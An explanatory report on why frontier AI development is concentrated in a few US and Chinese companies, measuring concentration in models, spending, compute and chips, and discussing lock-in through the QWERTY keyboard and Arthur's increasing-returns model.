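# Why AI development is concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies

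## What a leading AI model is made from

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. These companies, or the divisions of larger companies that do this work, are usually called frontier labs. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a division of Google. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

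Most of these models are large language models. Each contains a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which determine what text it produces in response to its input. Developers set the parameters by training the model rather than choosing them by hand. The computer has the model guess the next piece of a text, measures how far off the guess was, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To train a model well, a company needs computing power (compute), data, experienced people, software and money, in proportions that change from one stage of the work to the next.

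### From research idea to product

A new model usually starts as a collection of ideas for improving on the last one. A researcher might propose a different internal layout or a different mixture of computer code and ordinary prose in the training data. Trying each idea at full size would tie up a data center for months, so the team trains a series of small models with and without the change, plots how the error falls as the models grow, and extends the curve to the planned size. Many improvements seen in small models disappear in large ones. Each experiment uses far less computing power than the final run, but there are a great many of them, and someone has to judge which are worth the chip time.

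Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Most of this text comes from the public web, and engineers spend much of their effort removing duplicates and rubbish. Some researchers think the supply of good human writing is already exhausted; one set of projections has it running out between 2026 and 2032. Companies have therefore begun to pay for private material, as Amazon did when it licensed New York Times articles in May 2025. Text written by other models helps in some cases, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text yet.

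Carefully selected data can take a small group with little compute a long way, but it doesn't fully make up for a model's smaller size. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion parameters, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's lab xAI, has some 3 trillion. A survey by Stanford HAI describes their results on several tests as comparable, but its own chart shows a large gap on at least one of them. On the 2025 edition of a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, Olmo 3 scored 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scored 92.7 percent.

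The next step is pre-training, in which the model processes all that text. This can take more than 100 days and occupy many thousands of chips at once. No single chip can hold the whole model, so each handles a part and continually exchanges results with the others over a very fast network. The models that used the most compute in Stanford HAI's data, including Grok 3, drew more than 100 million watts during training. Failures are common at this scale. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware.

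Training a model also depends on software. Developers write the model in a framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX that supplies the standard parts. The framework calls kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip and that engineers usually tune to that chip. On Nvidia's chips, kernels run on the company's own platform, CUDA. A poorly tuned kernel leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers can improve their software instead of buying more chips.

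Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently but is not yet very useful. In post-training, the lab turns it into a product, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Synthetic data works well in post-training. The lab also tests the model for dangerous abilities. The larger companies do this under published rules, which they call a safety framework, for when to add safeguards or stop.

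A company keeps paying for compute after it releases a model, because the model uses compute each time it answers a customer, a process called inference. For a popular model, inference can overtake training in total energy use within months. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 45 came out through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' programs send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. Others were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

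Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how much a leading AI company spends on compute. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 55 cents for every dollar of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, some six times as much. Such commitments run over years. A single agreement with SpaceX could be worth tens of billions of dollars over three years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Still, the ratio means that Anthropic is counting on revenue or investment it does not yet have, and its suppliers are willing to count on it too. A newcomer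 with the same ideas and no customers would find such commitments harder to arrange.

### The layers of the industry

Even a lab with enough money also needs suppliers, because no lab makes its own chips from start to finish. A frontier model depends on a chain of companies. Chip designers draw up the circuits, and chip factories, called foundries, manufacture the chips. Cloud owners put the chips into data centers and either use them or rent them out. Labs train models on the chips, and application developers use the models to build products for particular users. The table lists the main companies in each layer in late 2026.

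| Layer | American companies and their main foreign suppliers | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; smaller programs at Meta and Microsoft | Huawei; also Alibaba and Baidu |
| Chip factory | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| Cloud owner | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu, ByteDance |
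| Frontier lab or leading developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, xAI (part of SpaceX) | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Application developer | Microsoft, Google and a very large number of smaller firms, such as the legal-software company Harvey | ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and many smaller firms |

Fabrication is the most concentrated step. TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those of the rivals Nvidia and AMD, and Stanford HAI calls it a single point of dependency for the whole supply chain, although the company began operating new capacity in the United States in 2025. The table leaves out other specialized suppliers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United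 States package and test the finished parts. Each of these steps is hard to enter because it requires specialized equipment, a great deal of capital and decades of experience.

Cloud owners are mostly hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centers. Analysts compare their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts each chip using its top rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The unit is rough because two chips with the same rating can still differ in how well they suit a given job.

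Several companies appear in more than one row. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and owns the data centers that house them. It also owns Google DeepMind, whose models it puts into its search engine and office software. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's fleet at around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. Alibaba covers a similar range in China, with a chip unit, a cloud business, the Qwen models, and shopping and payment apps where it can use them.

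Companies work in several layers of the AI industry for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that already runs data centers for its search engine or online shop buys so many chips that designing its own can save money. Its AI lab uses the chips, outside customers rent the spare capacity, and its existing products supply users from the first day. Profits from the older business also help. The five largest American technology firms put $400 billion into capital spending in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD worries that a firm in several layers can favor its own products, bundle AI with things people already use and make it costly for customers to leave.

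But the companies that own a layer are not always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Google DeepMind cannot use all of its parent's hardware, because Google rents a large portion to other firms or needs it for other purposes. Google therefore supplies labs that compete with its own, as does SpaceX, which owns xAI and sells compute to Anthropic. This arrangement may change. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions a plan by Anthropic to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

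### Tacit knowledge

Part of what experienced people bring to a training run is hard to describe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know and can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Engineers in a frontier lab pick it up by working on several large runs. Suppose the error suddenly jumps in the sixth week. The cause could be a bad batch of data, a failing chip, or a setting that was slightly too aggressive all along, or the jump could be a temporary fluctuation that will pass by morning. Stopping wastes the time of thousands of chips, and carrying on may ruin all the training since the last saved copy. Someone who has lived through a dozen such jumps will often guess right without being able to give a rule for it. Experienced people also have a feel for which results from the small experiments at the start will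 hold at a hundred times the size.

Google's researchers recorded a rare example of this in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. While they trained the largest version, the error spiked about 20 times. They fixed this by returning to a saved copy from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The skipped batches were not faulty in themselves, since they caused no spike when the team fed them to an earlier saved copy of the model. Anyone can now copy the remedy, but a team facing a new unexplained fault will need the kind of judgment that led Google's researchers to try it.

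If this kind of knowledge can't be learned from written sources, it has to be learned from people who have it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none that had managed it from published sources alone; the ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. His study shows that technical knowledge can depend on personal contact, but not how much this matters in AI.

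Tacit knowledge is different from secrets, which an employee could quickly write down if the employer allowed it. AI companies have many secrets too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models, and by Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A researcher who changes jobs carries both kinds of knowledge. But everyone can learn a secret once a company publishes it or it leaks, while tacit knowledge spreads only as fast as people can work alongside those who have it.

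### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly use two measures of how far a few firms dominate a market. The simpler is the concentration share, the combined share of the largest few. When Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, that is a five-firm share. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

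HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the largest three hold 90 percent, and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 percent each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is a little over three in this example. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share alone would, so the HHI can differ between markets with the same concentration share. If the four firms held 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, the largest three would still have 90 percent, but the HHI would be 4,200.

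American regulators use the index to screen mergers. Under the guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. They presume the same if a merger leaves one firm with more than 30 percent of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. The companies may try to rebut the presumption. In the four-firm example, a merger of the two smallest would raise the HHI from 3,000 to 3,400, so the agencies would presume harm. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. After the change of government, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines would stay in effect, and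 the agencies had kept them as of July 2026, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (2026).

A high HHI score is not illegal in itself, and it depends heavily on how the market is defined. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own a very small share of AI chips but are among the largest users of them. Calculating the HHI also requires every firm's market share, but AI companies publish so little that estimates often give only the share of the largest few firms.

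Either measure describes a market at one moment, but not how it got there. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. A technology or company that happened to start early can then stay ahead of a rival that would have served people just as well or better.

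## How concentrated AI development is

AI development looks mildly or extremely concentrated depending on the measure. If every notable model counts once, the field is about as concentrated as a market of ten equal firms. Customer spending and computing power are more concentrated, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips.

### Models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly index, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them and worked with universities on another five. One came from a university alone, and two from other kinds of organization. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

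Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, whose staff decide which models are notable. According to Epoch AI's database documentation, a trained model qualifies if it is the best in existence at a task of real interest, has more than a million monthly users, has more than 5,000 citations, or matters to the history of the field. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff may add other models that they judge equally important.

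The cost test favors companies, since a developer can get onto the list by spending heavily. A university can still qualify if its model beats every other model at something. The citation test matters little for recent models, because few papers get thousands of citations within a year.

The list doesn't include every model. Epoch AI's staff follow the news, company announcements and benchmarks, and *AI Models*, Epoch AI's overview of the database, also describes an automated weekly search. Staff usually add a famous model within days, but an obscure one can take months. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, they prefer the one that used the most compute, so a company can't inflate its total much by publishing small variants.

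These delays help explain why Stanford HAI has published two sets of national figures. The first edition of the chapter, which uses a copy of the database made on February 12, 2026, lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. The chapter's web page gives 59 and 35. Those numbers match a revised edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, which uses a copy from April 22. By then the list had grown from 95 models to 102, of which 93 came from companies and two from universities.

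Seven extra models are too few to explain the whole change, however. The country counts add up to 89 on the February chart and 107 on the April chart, an increase of 18. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so a joint project can count more than once, but the seven new models would have needed two or three countries each to account for the increase. Epoch AI probably also filled in or corrected the countries of models already on the list. In both versions, the United States and China together account for about nine in ten of the country credits. The direction of the yearly trend is less certain, because the total fell slightly from 98 in 2024 if the correct count is 95 but rose slightly if it is 102.

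Stanford HAI gives no HHI, but its chart of models by organization contains what the calculation needs. In the February version, 20 organizations have 19, 12, 11, 7, 5, 4, 4 and 4 models, then five have 3, two have 2 and five have 1. That makes 90 in all. OpenAI's share is 19 out of 90, or 21.1 percent, and its square is about 446. Google adds 178 points and Alibaba 149. It is quicker to square the counts themselves and divide by the square of the total:

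HHI = 10,000 × (19² + 12² + 11² + 7² + 5² + 3 × 4² + 5 × 3² + 2 × 2² + 5 × 1²) / 90²

= 10,000 × 806 / 8,100 ≈ 995

The chart's total is 90 rather than 95, probably because it leaves out some organizations, and it also seems to count a joint model once for each partner. Dividing by 95² instead gives about 890, and the April chart gives 990. All of these figures are far below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 90 models, or 47 percent, but the index stays low because the other 48 are spread across 17 organizations, which together add only 222 points.

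A count of releases is a poor measure of market share. It gives the same weight to a model with hundreds of millions of users and to one that a few thousand researchers downloaded. A company can move up the ranking by releasing many models, even if few people want them. The count also omits models that nobody outside the company knows about. And it treats developers as independent, although Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google, whose own lab is a direct competitor.

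One way to correct for size is to weight each model by its training compute. When the writer Dror Poleg did this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (2026), using Epoch AI's database, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total. Epoch AI regards its "confident" estimates of training compute as accurate to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones only to within a factor of 30. Errors that large could easily change how the companies rank, but they are less likely to put a third country close to the top two.

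### Customers' spending

Customer spending is a better measure of market power than the number of releases, but most public data on spending comes from investors with a stake in the results.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The firm's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on models at about 56 percent. The executives expected that share to fall to 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

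Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* that Anthropic had 32 percent of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI 25 percent, Google 20, Meta 9 and DeepSeek 1. For 2025 as a whole, AIGazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* reports shares of 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI, 21 for Google and 8 for Meta.

So each investor's survey puts the company it has backed in the lead. The two firms surveyed different people, so this doesn't mean that either distorted its numbers. Heise online's *Changing of the guard* explains that Menlo's mid-2025 figures cover larger American companies and well-funded start-ups and leave out consumer products. Start-ups that write a lot of software with AI may well choose differently from a bank or a carmaker.

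The two surveys agree much better on concentration. Menlo's 2025 shares give an HHI of at least 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834. In the a16z survey, OpenAI's share alone contributes 3,136. Both figures are well above the 1,800 threshold and about three times the figure for models. Both surveys omit most of the Chinese market, where different companies lead, so they describe Western business customers rather than the world.

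These market shares also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's share of the market Menlo measured fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2025 shares therefore probably understate Anthropic's position in late 2026.

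Adoption surveys can't be used to calculate an HHI because companies often use more than one model. In the a16z survey, 78 percent of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent had Anthropic's, so at least 22 percent used both.

### Who owns the computing power

Control of compute is another measure of concentration, because a lab can't train or sell a large model without chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter said their share rose from about 60 percent to two-thirds, so the exact level is uncertain by several points. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, and Meta owns roughly a tenth.

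Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It first works out how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and the average price of a chip, and then divides the chips among the buyers. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because each company has so far kept the chips it designed. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to China, and it estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its data centers.

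Nvidia's sales are harder to break down by customer. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't give each one's share, according to Epoch AI's methodology. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

Epoch AI checks such figures against the buyers' reported spending on buildings and equipment. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median.

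These estimates measure control more than legal ownership, since some data centers belong partly to outside investors. A chip can also count as owned for weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The figures exclude smuggled chips, which matter mostly for China. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers, and that their share has been falling. Smuggling is unlikely to close a gap of millions of chips. One estimate, with wide uncertainty, is that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

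Epoch AI's shares are enough to estimate a range for the HHI. Google and Meta contribute about 625 and 100 points. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own 36 percent of the world's compute. If the three were equally large, they would add 432 points, for a total of 1,157. If one of them were as large as Google and another had the rest, the total would be about 1,470. The many smaller owners add a little more, so the index is probably between 1,200 and 1,600. That is higher than the index for models but below the regulators' threshold.

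### Who uses it

Labs rent compute from cloud owners, so the companies that own compute aren't always the ones that use it. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
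| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The intervals are wide because the labs disclose little. OpenAI is the exception. It has published the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI uses the same mix of chip models as Nvidia sells. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

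The main source for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for OpenAI's own investors. Epoch AI allows that OpenAI may be wrong. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity but reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. At Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI lab's compute from the rest of the company's. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use a lot of their machine-learning compute to choose the ads and posts that people see.

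OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three labs that were not part of a large advertising or cloud company at the time, together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the three labs used about 22 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs used just under 30 percent. Epoch AI therefore gives a range of 20 to 30 percent. Including the machines on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add up to five percentage points.

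The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI doesn't have a full account of the rest, but suggests that it went partly to advertising and recommendations, smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and work on images, biology and robotics.

Alibaba is ahead of Anthropic in the model count, 11 to seven, but Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned about a million, just over 5 percent of the 20 million total. Chinese companies can rent more abroad, so their real supply is larger, but Alibaba has to share it with every other Chinese developer.

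How concentrated the use of compute looks depends on how the market is defined. If the market consists of the five labs in the table, the HHI is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If it consists of all 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, the same labs contribute only about 330 points. The first definition is a little too narrow. Any five-firm market scores at least 2,000, even if the firms have equal shares, and adding the leading Chinese labs would lower the result. The second is a little too broad, because it includes chips used for tasks such as ranking Instagram posts, which don't help a new lab compete with OpenAI unless their owners are willing to rent them out.

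The labs' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled. If two labs together started with 20 percent of the stock and those growth rates continued, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because chip production would soon limit growth at that speed.

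More recent figures show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, since the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Part of Anthropic's growth also comes from capacity that xAI, another lab in the table, had been using. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what xAI had been using. The deal changes who uses the chips but does not affect the ownership figures.

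### Chips

Most of these companies buy their chips from Nvidia. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Nvidia's share alone, when squared, adds at least 3,600 points to the index, double the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Nvidia's position is even stronger among researchers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers mention particular chips, and projects that Nvidia will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions in 2026, or about 91 percent. The two measures differ partly because Google's millions of TPUs add a lot to total computing power, while the number of papers depends on which chips ordinary research groups can get. Large companies also publish little about the hardware behind their best models.

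Nvidia's share of compute may be falling. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google's stock of TPUs was only about twice that at the end of 2025. Some of the new chips may go to other companies, since Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. Those sales would reduce Nvidia's lead without necessarily increasing Google's share of the world's compute.

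It would not reduce the dependence on TSMC, which still makes almost all of these chips, according to the November update of Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main exception is Huawei, which relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC. If TSMC had 95 percent of this market, the HHI would be above 9,000.

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put its packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. (A wafer is a silicon disk on which a foundry makes many chips at once.) Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all compete for that capacity, so a lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

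## How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

A company or technology may dominate a market because it is better than its rivals, because it started earlier, or both, and its market share alone doesn't show which. In the 1980s, the Stanford economists Paul David and Brian Arthur worked out how a small early lead can grow until a later and possibly better rival has no chance. Economists call the result lock-in, meaning that people keep a technology because they would lose more than they gain by switching.

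### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) examines why computer keyboards still have the letters QWERTY at the top left. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began developing a typewriter in 1867. The metal bars that carried its letters jammed if a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error until the bars jammed less often. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873.

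Sales were slow, and the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then brought out typewriters that had no typebars and so did not need Sholes's QWERTY arrangement. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had the letters DHIATENSOR in their main row, which can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

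David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, because offices could more easily hire people who already knew the keys, and each machine sold made the layout more worth learning. It was also cheaper to move the keys on a machine than to retrain a typist, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another office.

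David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". In 1932 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a keyboard layout that its supporters considered much faster. According to David, U.S. Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

### Arthur's model

David drew on a mathematical model from his colleague Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, a long line of people each choose once between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A, the other half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it, which economists call increasing returns. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive.

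Suppose that a person's natural favorite is worth 2 points more than the alternative, and that each earlier user adds 0.1 point. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, someone who naturally prefers B compares:

value of A = 0.1 × n_A

value of B = 2 + 0.1 × n_B

This person chooses A only if 0.1 × (n_A − n_B) is greater than 2, which means A must lead by more than 20 users. Until then, everyone follows their own taste (assuming they also do so when the lead is exactly 20), and each new user is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A leads by 21, even people who prefer B choose A. That increases the lead and gives the next person more reason to choose A, so B never gets another user.

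The average time until lock-in follows from the standard theory of random walks. Let T(d) be the average number of people still to arrive before lock-in when A leads by d. One more person arrives, and the lead becomes d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chances, so

T(d) = 1 + ½ T(d + 1) + ½ T(d − 1), with T(21) = T(−21) = 0.

The solution is T(d) = 21² − d², so from an even start, lock-in takes 21², or 441, people on average. If it happened after exactly 441 arrivals, the winner would have 231 users and the loser 210, or about 52 percent against 48. The market would still look evenly divided even though the outcome was already settled.

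Early luck matters a lot. If A begins with seven extra users, perhaps because its inventor taught a class, its chance of winning rises from one half to (21 + 7)/42, or two-thirds. A subsidy for B also works better early. One point is enough to win back the people who naturally prefer B when A leads by 25, but it has no effect when A leads by 100, because they would then give up 8 points by choosing B.

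Without increasing returns, there is no lock-in. If earlier users don't make a technology more attractive, everyone follows their own taste. The lead still varies by chance, and after 10,000 arrivals it is typically around 100, a split of only 50.5 percent to 49.5. The shares get closer to equal as more people arrive. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out. If each earlier user subtracted 0.1 point from a technology's appeal, a lead of more than 20 would send everyone to the technology that was behind, and the market would again end up evenly split.

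To keep the model simple, Arthur assumed that nobody can wait, change technology later or plan ahead. He also assumed that nobody owns A or B, so no company can cut its price to catch up. Finally, he assumed that extra users always add value, and noted that two technologies may share a market if they stop doing so. In the example, if only the first 15 users of each technology added value, they could add at most 1.5 points, too few to outweigh a natural preference of 2. Foresight doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, because people may choose the technology they expect to win. Arthur (1989) argued in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that such expectations can make lock-in more likely.

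### From typists to developers

A software developer choosing a tool today, such as the framework PyTorch or Nvidia's chip platform CUDA, is in much the same position as a typist in the 1890s. One developer prefers a tool that makes errors easy to find, and another prefers one that runs faster, but other people's choices also matter. Users of the common tool write tutorials and publish libraries of ready-made code for it, and they have usually already answered a beginner's questions online. Employers name the tool in job adverts, so students learn it, and new employees can get help from colleagues who know it. Each of these benefits works like the 0.1 point in Arthur's model.

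Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said that Sun launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

Economists distinguish several reasons why a common technology is hard to leave. A learning effect means that the technology improves through use, for example because engineers fix the faults that users report. These improvements remain even if most users later leave. A network effect means that users benefit from others using the same technology. Douglas Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a particular track width when more of its connecting railways use it. A switching cost is whatever a user spends or loses by changing technology, including rewritten code, retraining and lost performance, even if nobody else uses that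 technology.

Switching costs discourage people from leaving a technology they already use, but they don't affect a student writing a first program, so a technology with no other advantage will lose ground as newcomers enter the field. Network effects influence newcomers as well. They can also keep everyone on one technology even when all of them would benefit from moving to another. Suppose that 100 developers use technology A, that each gets 0.1 point for every user of the same technology, including themselves, and that technology B gives each of its users 2 extra points. Each developer now gets 10 points. If all of them moved to B, each would get 12, but a developer who moved alone would get only 2.1. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes this kind of trap, in which staying is the best choice for each person as long as the others stay,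 but leaves the group worse off.

However, if each developer would lose 3 points by moving to B and gain only 2, the group should stay where it is. B is still the better technology, and the developers might wish they had started with it.

Arthur thought most real cases were simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions. By the time conditions change, users and their other equipment depend on it. One example he gave in 1983 was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s.

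### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard story and the conclusions that others drew from it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. They gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*.

Much of the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard layout comes from a 1944 Navy experiment. After 83 hours of training on Dvorak, 14 typists had raised their average speed from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the Navy calculated the two gains differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the measured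 starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout and was serving in the Navy, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

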